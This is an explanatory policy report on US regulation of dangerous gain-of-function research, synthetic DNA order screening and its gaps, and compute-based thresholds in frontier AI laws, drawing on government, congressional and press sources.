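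Because the programme depends on a list, a scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may have nothing to register until officials add the new virus. The programme also deals mainly with whether a laboratory can keep an agent safe and secure. A few experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to a useful drug, need special approval. Otherwise, a registered laboratory can decide what to study.

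### Bird flu and a list of experiments

The NIH-funded bird flu experiments of 2011 showed why the choice of experiment matters. Critics worried that the altered viruses might escape and that someone might misuse the published results. Even a secure laboratory with trustworthy staff could publish a method that helped someone else do harm.

One of the two teams worked in the Netherlands, where American licensing rules did not apply, but NIH could still attach conditions to the team's grant.

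Scientists working on the H5N1 virus voluntarily paused their research for about a year, until January 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two documents the US government released in February 2013, which set out new policies for research with H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

The government had already adopted a policy on dual-use research in 2012, which told federal agencies to look for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other funded institutions a similar job. Only projects that met both conditions needed extra review, so making the Ebola virus more harmful qualified, but doing the same to an unlisted virus did not. Researchers could check the lists in a few minutes, but the lists did not cover dangers that the drafters had not foreseen.

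### The funding pause and what followed it

In 2014 several government laboratories had safety failures unconnected with the bird flu work. That October, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and HHS announced a pause in funding for some gain-of-function research. In biology, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so the term covers much ordinary science. According to the Congressional Research Service, the pause applied more narrowly, to projects that aimed to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

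The pause initially affected 18 federally funded projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, though the details are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work that might be covered. The Service could not determine which of 36 projects on an initial list eventually stopped, so it is difficult to judge what the pause prevented or what harm it did.

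The wording of the pause also caused a long dispute about an NIH-funded project that altered a bat coronavirus at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics think the pause should have covered the project. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project fell outside the rules.

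The argument grew much more heated after the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the pandemic had probably begun with a laboratory or research accident, while the minority considered both an accident and a natural origin plausible.

OSTP published guidance in January 2017 for reviewing projects that would create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. HHS turned it into a review process that December, and funding could resume for projects that passed. No other department set up such a process, but this may not have mattered much, since only HHS later reported funding this kind of research.

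In 2023, both the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and GAO recommended extending federal oversight to privately funded research in some circumstances. The government's next policy, in May 2024, did not do so. It required special review for more federally funded studies, though not as many more as an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in the *New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

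The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it.

### The executive order of May 2025

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies also had to suspend funding for such research within the United States until the Office of Science and Technology Policy produced a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

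It also gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that had no federal funding and so fell outside the funding rules. If the government lacked the legal powers to do this, OSTP was to send the President a proposal for legislation.

NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order. According to Elliott (2025), on 18 June it told institutions to review all their projects by 30 June and report any that met the definition. Twelve days is very little time for a large university to check hundreds of projects against a definition only a few weeks old.

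Some scientists welcomed the order, including Lipsitch, who did so cautiously. Others told *Science* that its vague wording might restrict research with low risks and high potential benefits, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praises some of the order's measures but warns that the order threatens research that protects Americans from disease.

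The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, but the new policy is dated 20 July 2026. In the meantime, suspended projects had to wait, and it was unclear which of the older policies still applied to other projects.

### Outcomes instead of lists

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, the 2017 guidance and the 2024 policy, but leaves the select agent programme in place. The table shows how the target of the rules has changed.

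| Rule | What brings research under it | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent programme | Holding a listed agent | Everyone in the country |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | A listed experiment with a listed agent | Federal agencies and institutions they fund |
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Aiming to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Projects with federal funding |
| Review process, 2017 | Work with enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Projects with HHS funding |
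| Policy of July 2026 | A dangerous outcome with any biological agent | Federal agencies, and researchers and institutions they fund |

Under the 2026 policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets both parts of a definition. The first part is that it seeks or achieves at least one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
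- disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

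The second part is that the research could significantly harm society, for example by overwhelming hospitals with patients, causing serious trade losses in agriculture, or spreading dangerous information. The definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, and some that only spoil food or equipment.

The Australian mousepox experiment shows the advantage of a rule based on outcomes. The researchers did not intend the result, and a list of dangerous human pathogens would not have included mousepox. But a deadlier virus is one of the seven outcomes, and the information the work revealed could have met the second part of the definition. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded team that got such a result would have to stop work if the result might meet the definition, and report it within 24 hours.

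The disadvantage is that the seven outcomes on their own cover a lot of harmless work. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test treatments, and this changes which species the virus can infect. Whether the policy prohibits such an experiment then depends entirely on its possible consequences for society, which are much harder to judge than whether a virus appears on a list.

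The U.S. Government policy sends borderline work, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, to a review body instead of prohibiting it. This category covers research that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and in serious harm to society. The chance of the outcome must be more than trivial, so experts can ignore results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A project moves from the reviewed category to the prohibited one when the risk becomes "substantial", but the policy gives no figure or test for what counts as substantial.

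The policy's treatment of risk-reduction plans makes the boundary even less clear. Researchers must write such a plan for borderline work, and the review body considers it before an agency funds the project. Yet under the policy's definitions, the plan cannot be used to allow either dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Presumably the drafters want researchers to change the experiment until it no longer comes close to the prohibited outcomes. If so, the body would mostly approve redesigned experiments, and some research that appears eligible for review might never go ahead in its original form.

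### Duties, checks and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether a project meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. Researchers must also name the main people involved, including foreign collaborators, and keep checking for new dangers during the project.

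The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest in the research they review. The institution must also train its researchers every year, check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever funds it, and appoint an official to certify that applications are accurate. This is a considerable burden on laboratories whose work has nothing to do with pandemics, because someone must check even a botanist's project and keep a record, though a quick look might be enough.

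The agency considering the application then checks the researcher's answer and passes borderline projects to a single government-wide review body. Its members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, agencies can request a review of no more than 30 days.

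The review body may also randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers deny that their work is dangerous, but it doesn't have to audit any. Even at the full rate, a researcher who made one false statement would have a 75% chance of avoiding an audit, and one who made a false statement every year for five years would have a 24% chance of never being audited. Audits will therefore deter dishonesty only if the penalties are severe.

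The penalties are severe for a laboratory that depends on public money. An agency can immediately withdraw a laboratory's current funding and bar it from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It can also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor their scientists. False certifications could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who obtained federal money dishonestly, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf.

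This system still relies heavily on scientists to identify dangers in their own work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has campaigned against risky pathogen research, argues that this is a strength because lead researchers know their experiments better than any government official does. They probably do, but they also have the most to lose by admitting that a project is dangerous. The other checks are valuable mainly because they involve people with less at stake.

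The "independent third-party review body" may be less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, and it will make only nonbinding recommendations to them. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, which is an improvement on relying on a funder's own staff. But if the body and NIH disagreed about a project that NIH wanted to support, the policy appears to leave the decision to NIH.

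### Where the policy stops

The prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research applies to projects with federal funding. Other projects have lighter duties or none, as the table shows.

| Type of project | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | No dangerous gain-of-function research; outside review of borderline work |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life sciences money | The institution must check the project and report dangerous or borderline work every year |
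| Any project at an institution without federal money | Nothing, though the government strongly encourages equivalent checks |
| Purely computational | No prohibition, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

A university with federal grants could therefore host a dangerous project that a private donor paid for, as long as the university reported it. The policy strongly encourages universities to have procedures for stopping such research but does not clearly require them to use those procedures. Few universities would want to tell NIH that they were doing something NIH considers too dangerous to fund, so the reporting duty may discourage the work anyway. The public might never hear about such projects, because funding agencies can treat the reports as confidential business information.

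A company without federal money doesn't have to report. The government warns that ignoring its advice may affect the company's later eligibility for grants and contracts, but that matters only if the company wants them. The sanction works best against large public universities, which already have safety committees and a reputation to protect, and has no effect on a rich individual who wants to fund a risky experiment in a rented laboratory.

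The drafters acknowledged this gap in the policy's first footnote, which states that stopping all such research by American entities will require "additional statutory action" and leaves the options to a working group of several agencies. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy and any necessary legislative proposal within 180 days, a deadline that had passed more than eight months earlier.

A coronavirus study at Boston University caused public concern in 2022. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that university officials said the rules on risky pathogen research did not apply because the study had no federal funding. Whether the government reviewed the experiment beforehand therefore depended on who paid for it, which has no bearing on how dangerous the virus was. This does not mean the experiment was unsafe.

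The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that it is difficult to tell how much private research wider rules would cover. The amount may be small, since research on pandemic viruses is expensive and rarely leads quickly to a product. But a ban on federal funding gives anyone determined to continue a reason to look for private money, so the ban itself could increase the amount of research that current rules don't cover.

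The policy also leaves a gap for computational research. Scientists can use software, including AI, to design a new form of biological agent without breaking the policy, as long as no entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a federally funded proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

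Leaving computation mostly unregulated is reasonable because a design cannot infect anyone and a rule on biological software would affect a huge amount of useful work. But a design is also easy to copy, so somebody outside the policy could make what a federally funded laboratory had only designed. A 2024 *New York Times* article called for the government to regulate such computational tools, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. It also called on Congress to apply the 2024 policy's rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens to all research, regardless of funding.

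### Critics and supporters

Lipsitch wants strict controls, but he was less enthusiastic about the 2026 policy than he had been about its predecessor. He told *Science* that the ways agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). A cautious official could use the policy's definition to stop routine work on viruses, while a lenient one could decide that almost nothing has a "substantial" risk of harming society.

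Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Wain-Hobson responds that NIH, which pays for much of this research, would have no reason to want that. But a vague rule can have the effect that Evans and colleagues feared without anyone intending it, especially when a mistake could cost a researcher five years of federal funding.

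The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping some of the research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and better training. These measures could make accidents less likely but would do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

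Wain-Hobson calls the society's warning nonsense, partly because the policy's categories resemble seven that a National Academy of Sciences committee proposed in 2004. But that committee wanted experts to review and discuss such experiments beforehand and did not propose a ban on funding them, so the categories' long history does not show that the warning is wrong.

The underlying disagreement is about how useful the research is. Supporters of gain-of-function studies say that learning how viruses might change helps scientists prepare vaccines and recognise dangerous strains early. Critics reply that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could work just as well. GAO reviewed literature published mainly between 2019 and 2024 and interviewed eight experts. It reported that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. It found broad agreement that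 the work can be risky, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

GAO's findings support strict review more clearly than they support a ban. They suggest that the benefits of enhancing a pathogen are mostly indirect, which is a good reason to ask for a strong justification, but they don't show that every such experiment would lack one. The policy seems to allow for this, since reviewers are asked to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. Reviewers therefore have some discretion within what officials describe as a prohibition.

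In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the official case for the policy. He describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and says it will come with strong enforcement and independent assessment. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Wain-Hobson quotes, he compares the care the policy requires to that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, by Bhattacharya's account, started the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942 only after calculating that there was no chance it would blow up Chicago.

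The comparison exaggerates what biologists can know. Fermi could measure how neutrons behaved in uranium and calculate what would happen when he added more uranium. Virologists have no comparable equation for predicting whether a new mutation will spread among people, so even the most careful researcher may have to guess.

### Guidance and legislation by October 2026

The policy sets several deadlines, which helps explain why summaries of it differ. The government-wide review body should exist within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. Agencies have 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to adopt guidance for their own programmes and add the new terms to grants and contracts. Institutions also have 180 days to set up their committees.

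None of those dates had arrived by early October, and neither the main guidance nor the review body seems to have appeared. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, that projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until it had its own requirements in place. Some scientists have therefore been waiting since mid-2025 to learn whether their work is prohibited, permitted or in need of changes.

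NIH has also proposed replacing its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which grew out of the 1976 rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites responses to a draft biosafety policy until 19 October. The draft would cover many known or potential biological hazards in biomedical laboratories, whether or not the work involves recombinant DNA, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Like the current guidelines, it would apply only to institutions with NIH support, according to NIH's comparison of the two (2026).

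Congress has considered several bills, but the main ones also work through federal funding. A Senate bill from February 2025 would deny federal research grants to institutions that carry out certain gain-of-function research. The bill could pressure a university to refuse private money for such work, but it would not affect a company that never applies for federal grants.

The Risky Research Review Act would go further in one respect, by creating an independent board whose decisions bind funding agencies such as NIH. The board could allow, pause or require changes to federally funded work, but it would have no authority over private research. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). A similar bill passed the committee in the previous Congress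 but never received a vote in the full Senate, and the new bill was still waiting for one in mid-2026.

GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal body assess the combined risks of all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The government had not acted on this recommendation by December 2025. Such a body could find out who was doing the work, though it might not have the power to stop an experiment.

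Congress can bind private laboratories, as it does through the select agent programme. But that programme lists exactly which agents people need permission to hold. A law that punished anyone whose research had a "substantial risk" of harming society would give much less warning, and a scientist might learn what it meant only after a prosecution. To extend the 2026 policy to everyone, Congress would probably have to define the prohibited work more precisely, and that definition might not cover another unexpected result like the mousepox virus. Congress could instead require every laboratory to report work that might produce one of the seven outcomes, and reserve criminal penalties for a short list of experiments.

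## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. A law on DNA sales would only have to reach these companies, while a law on dangerous experiments has to reach every laboratory. If every company checked its orders, the checks would cover every buyer, including private firms and amateurs whom no funding agency or licensing office knows about.

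The customers are also becoming more varied. Researchers from the US Army Corps of Engineers and several universities argue in *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* (Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) that governments can no longer restrict much of biotechnology to a small group of institutionally funded scientists with graduate training. Secondary schools and "biohackers" now use it too. Inspectors could not visit all these users, but a supplier deals with each one who orders synthetic DNA.

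The 1946 plan for nuclear energy also relied on controlling an input, but that input was uranium, which is scarce, while DNA is in every living cell. Checking at suppliers is useful only because making long pieces of DNA to order has been specialist work, and benchtop machines are starting to change that.

### Checking the sequence and the customer

A supplier screens an order by comparing it with a database of DNA from known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches a "sequence of concern", the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

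Checking only the sequence or only the customer is not enough. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same viral gene, so a match to a dangerous sequence does not show that anything is wrong. A supplier that checked only customers would have to investigate thousands of people who want harmless DNA, and might still approve a respectable scientist's order without noticing that it contained a toxin gene.

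The Department of Health and Human Services recommends both checks in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA. According to ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, the guidance also asks customers who pass on a sequence of concern to verify that the recipient is legitimate, and asks everyone involved to keep records of the transfer. Otherwise, a university that passed a supplier's checks might give the DNA to someone nobody had checked.

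### Why one careless supplier matters

If a supplier refuses an order, the customer can try another. The table shows the chance that a customer who picks suppliers at random from a large market will find one that doesn't screen.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Customer tries one supplier | Customer tries five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% |
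| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Raising coverage from 50% to 80% therefore does little to stop a persistent customer, and most of the benefit comes from adding the last few suppliers. These figures apply if a refusal has no other consequences. If suppliers also reported suspicious orders to the police, then at 80% coverage the first company the customer tried would have an 80% chance of reporting them. Partial coverage with reporting could deter many people, though it would not stop someone who already knew which company was careless.

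Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, has set a target close to the second row. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, and policies that leave criminals unsure which companies might let an order through. The goals depend on this uncertainty, because a customer who knew which companies didn't screen could order from one of them instead of choosing at random.

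Screening also puts careful suppliers at a commercial disadvantage. Gammack says that it costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer, who may then buy from a company that doesn't screen. Requiring every company to screen would remove much of this disadvantage because they would all have to pay for it. If screening added $5 to the cost of a $100 order, a careful company could charge $105 without worrying that a careless rival would charge $100. Customers would probably pay most of the extra cost.

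This helps explain why some suppliers want the government to regulate them. But established companies that already screen would also benefit if the rules were expensive for new competitors to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the main policy challenges. The suppliers may still be right about the danger, but Congress should be wary of letting them write the technical standards.

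### From voluntary practice to a condition of funding

Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse of the technique. By the mid-2000s, these organisations had developed screening software for gene synthesis companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the later development of American screening as a series of reactive steps by private bodies and the government.

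Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol based on federal guidance. Gammack thinks the protocol is useful but calls it "largely an honor system". Companies that don't want to follow it can stay out of the consortium.

In April 2024, OSTP, the White House science office, gave suppliers a financial incentive to screen orders. Anyone using federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, or a machine that makes it, had to choose a supplier that screened its orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Like the funding conditions on pathogen research, the requirement did not bind people who spent their own money. A supplier could also ignore the framework if it was willing to lose federally funded customers.

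Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump's order on biological research gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, according to a Rutgers University notice, but the replacement took 18 months.

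Suppliers meanwhile had to prepare for a stricter standard that the framework had scheduled for 13 October 2026. It would require them to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). About a month later, the White House replaced the whole framework.

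The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, issued on 5 November 2026, has stronger checks and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, must verify the screening system. It will also send test orders to check whether suppliers and their systems catch dangerous sequences. Previously, the government relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

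The screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules, and their institutions, face much the same penalties as under the July policy on pathogen research.

Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the change from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but he doubts whether NIST will get enough money to do so much work in a short time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a report in *Science*. The government plans to phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they will not apply in full until October 2027.

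The table compares these arrangements with the main bill before Congress.

| Arrangement | Who has a duty | Consequence for a supplier that does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Members, by agreement | No legal penalty |
| Federal guidance, 2023 | Nobody | None |
| Framework, 2024 | Buyers using federal life sciences funding | Loses those buyers |
| National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loses those buyers |
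| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (bill) | Everyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to US customers | Court orders and damages |

The policy might still affect private customers. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone, and a company with both kinds of customer might find a single procedure simpler. But a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The government says it wants to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that the policy has no way to enforce this. A future president could also weaken the policy without asking Congress.

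### Bills that would bind every supplier

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January 2026. It would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to makers and resellers of synthesis machines sold there, whether or not the customer has federal funding. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write rules requiring checks on both sequences and customers, and would have to review them at least every two years.

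The bill would have the government audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could lose its certification if it didn't. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop violations and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. Damages of that size might bankrupt a small supplier but would matter much less to a large one, so the court's power to stop violations is probably the more important sanction.

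The bill is somewhat ambiguous about what losing certification would mean. People with federal funds could no longer buy from the supplier, but the bill does not expressly bar it from selling to others. If the final rules left this unclear, a supplier that had failed its tests might keep selling to private customers until the government won a court case.

AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes two other bills. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would also make screening mandatory, while the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would direct NIST to develop technical standards. Suppliers could use those standards to screen well, but they wouldn't have to screen unless another law required it.

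In Assembly Bill 1864, California legislators have proposed mandatory screening within the state. Gammack prefers a national law because customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept its biotechnology companies despite strict local rules, which offers little reassurance because ordering DNA from another state is much easier than moving a laboratory.

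Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists these groups in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening. The AI companies were asking the government to regulate another industry, which might reduce the pressure to restrict what their own models can do in biology.

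By 12 November 2026, Congress had passed neither the Cotton-Klobuchar bill nor a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and get a law passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce a new version because bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends.

### Foreign suppliers and desktop machines

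The Senate bill defines a supplier by where its customers are, so a foreign company would have to screen orders if it sold to Americans. Hopkins argues that access to the American market could persuade foreign companies to screen without a treaty. She also discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. If several large markets had similar requirements, an exporter would have a strong reason to use one screening system for all its orders.

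This would have less influence on a company that sold nothing to those markets. A customer in a country without screening rules could order from it, and a pathogen made there could spread anywhere. The definition also seems to leave out an American company that sells only to customers abroad. NTI recommends that it cover sales to customers inside and outside the country.

Benchtop DNA synthesisers are a harder problem because their owners can make DNA without placing an order. The November policy in effect requires manufacturers to build the supplier's checks into machines bought under it, which must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. It permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

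These requirements apply only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that the many machines already in use could still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, according to 王. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing desktop machines, which their 2030 targets depend on.

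Unscreened machines that laboratories buy before a universal law takes effect could remain in use for years. If the machines become cheap and capable enough to replace most orders, regulators will again have to deal with many users instead of a few suppliers. This is a good reason to set rules early for manufacturers, who are easier to find than their customers will be.

### False alarms, privacy and the list of sequences

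Almost all customers have legitimate reasons for ordering DNA, so even an accurate screening system will mostly flag harmless orders. Suppose that one order in a million is malicious, and that the software flags every malicious order but also 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 harmless orders for each malicious one. If staff spent half an hour reviewing each flagged order, they would spend about 5,000 hours for each malicious order flagged.

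Better software would reduce this burden, as would exempting sequences that look suspicious but are known to be safe. The 2024 framework allowed suppliers to exempt flagged sequences with no known risk of causing disease or acting as a toxin, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Senate bill would permit exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products, and faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record. Faster reviews would help most scientists, but suppliers would still need to check whoever placed the order, because a malicious person might work at a respected university.

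Screening also gives suppliers and the government sensitive information. An order can reveal which drug a company is developing or what a scientist plans to publish. The Senate bill calls for methods that let suppliers compare possible threats without revealing more than necessary, and would exempt the customer information they submit from public records requests. The exemption would help protect companies from competitors, but it would not limit how the government uses the information. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by restricting how long officials keep reports about orders that turn out to be harmless, and what else they may use them for.

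The list of dangerous sequences needs protection too, since a malicious reader could use it to find the most harmful biology and learn what suppliers are looking for. But outside scientists can't correct mistakes in a list they can't see. To balance these concerns, the Senate bill would let people recommend changes confidentially and require strong security for the data. It would also allow the government to add a newly discovered danger provisionally, before a full review. Adding a harmless sequence by mistake would usually just delay an order, which is much less serious than banning an experiment.

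Lists and software need regular maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests, and screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The article argues that somebody must pay for regular updates, test them and make sure suppliers install them. If a law required suppliers to pass a test only once, it would soon give false reassurance.

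### Work that screening would miss

Screening mainly helps keep dangerous DNA from people who should not have it, and does much less to prevent accidents by legitimate users. For example, a supplier would probably have approved an order from the Australian mousepox researchers. Rules about experiments would therefore still be needed even under a universal screening law.

Some dangerous work also requires no synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists have many other ways to alter genetic material, and she calls screening one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparations and other defences that would help in any pandemic, whether natural or caused by people.

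In response, Sentinel Bio has started a programme to explore checks at companies that run experiments for clients, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes). Checks at each of these could cover customers who never order synthetic DNA, but each would need its own definition of what is dangerous and its own system for checking customers. Monrad and colleagues see DNA screening as a way to learn how to design such systems.

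They also admit that technical progress could make DNA screening less reliable than they had hoped, and are prepared to give it lower priority if that happens. The Senate bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government prepares a wider strategy. A temporary measure may still be worth adopting, especially when the industry already knows how to do it, but its benefit shrinks each year Congress waits.

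## Frontier AI laws that cover companies, models or uses

DNA suppliers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. No comparable list exists for AI models, so legislators have had to find another sign that a developer's work might be dangerous. In the United States they have mostly settled on training compute and the developer's revenue. Some critics would base the rules on the company rather than the model, and others on how people use the model.

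### The case against counting compute

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for regulating frontier AI by company. Dean Ball is a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their main example of regulating by model is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

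The machine learning literature contained no evidence that models above this line were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

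Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough measures, but they object to using training compute because developers have found other ways to make models more capable. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time, so part of its ability comes from compute used while it runs, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

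Newer training methods also make compute harder to count. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers thought that later stages of training took 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a law would have to answer:

- Does the total include compute that another model used to generate training data?
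- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
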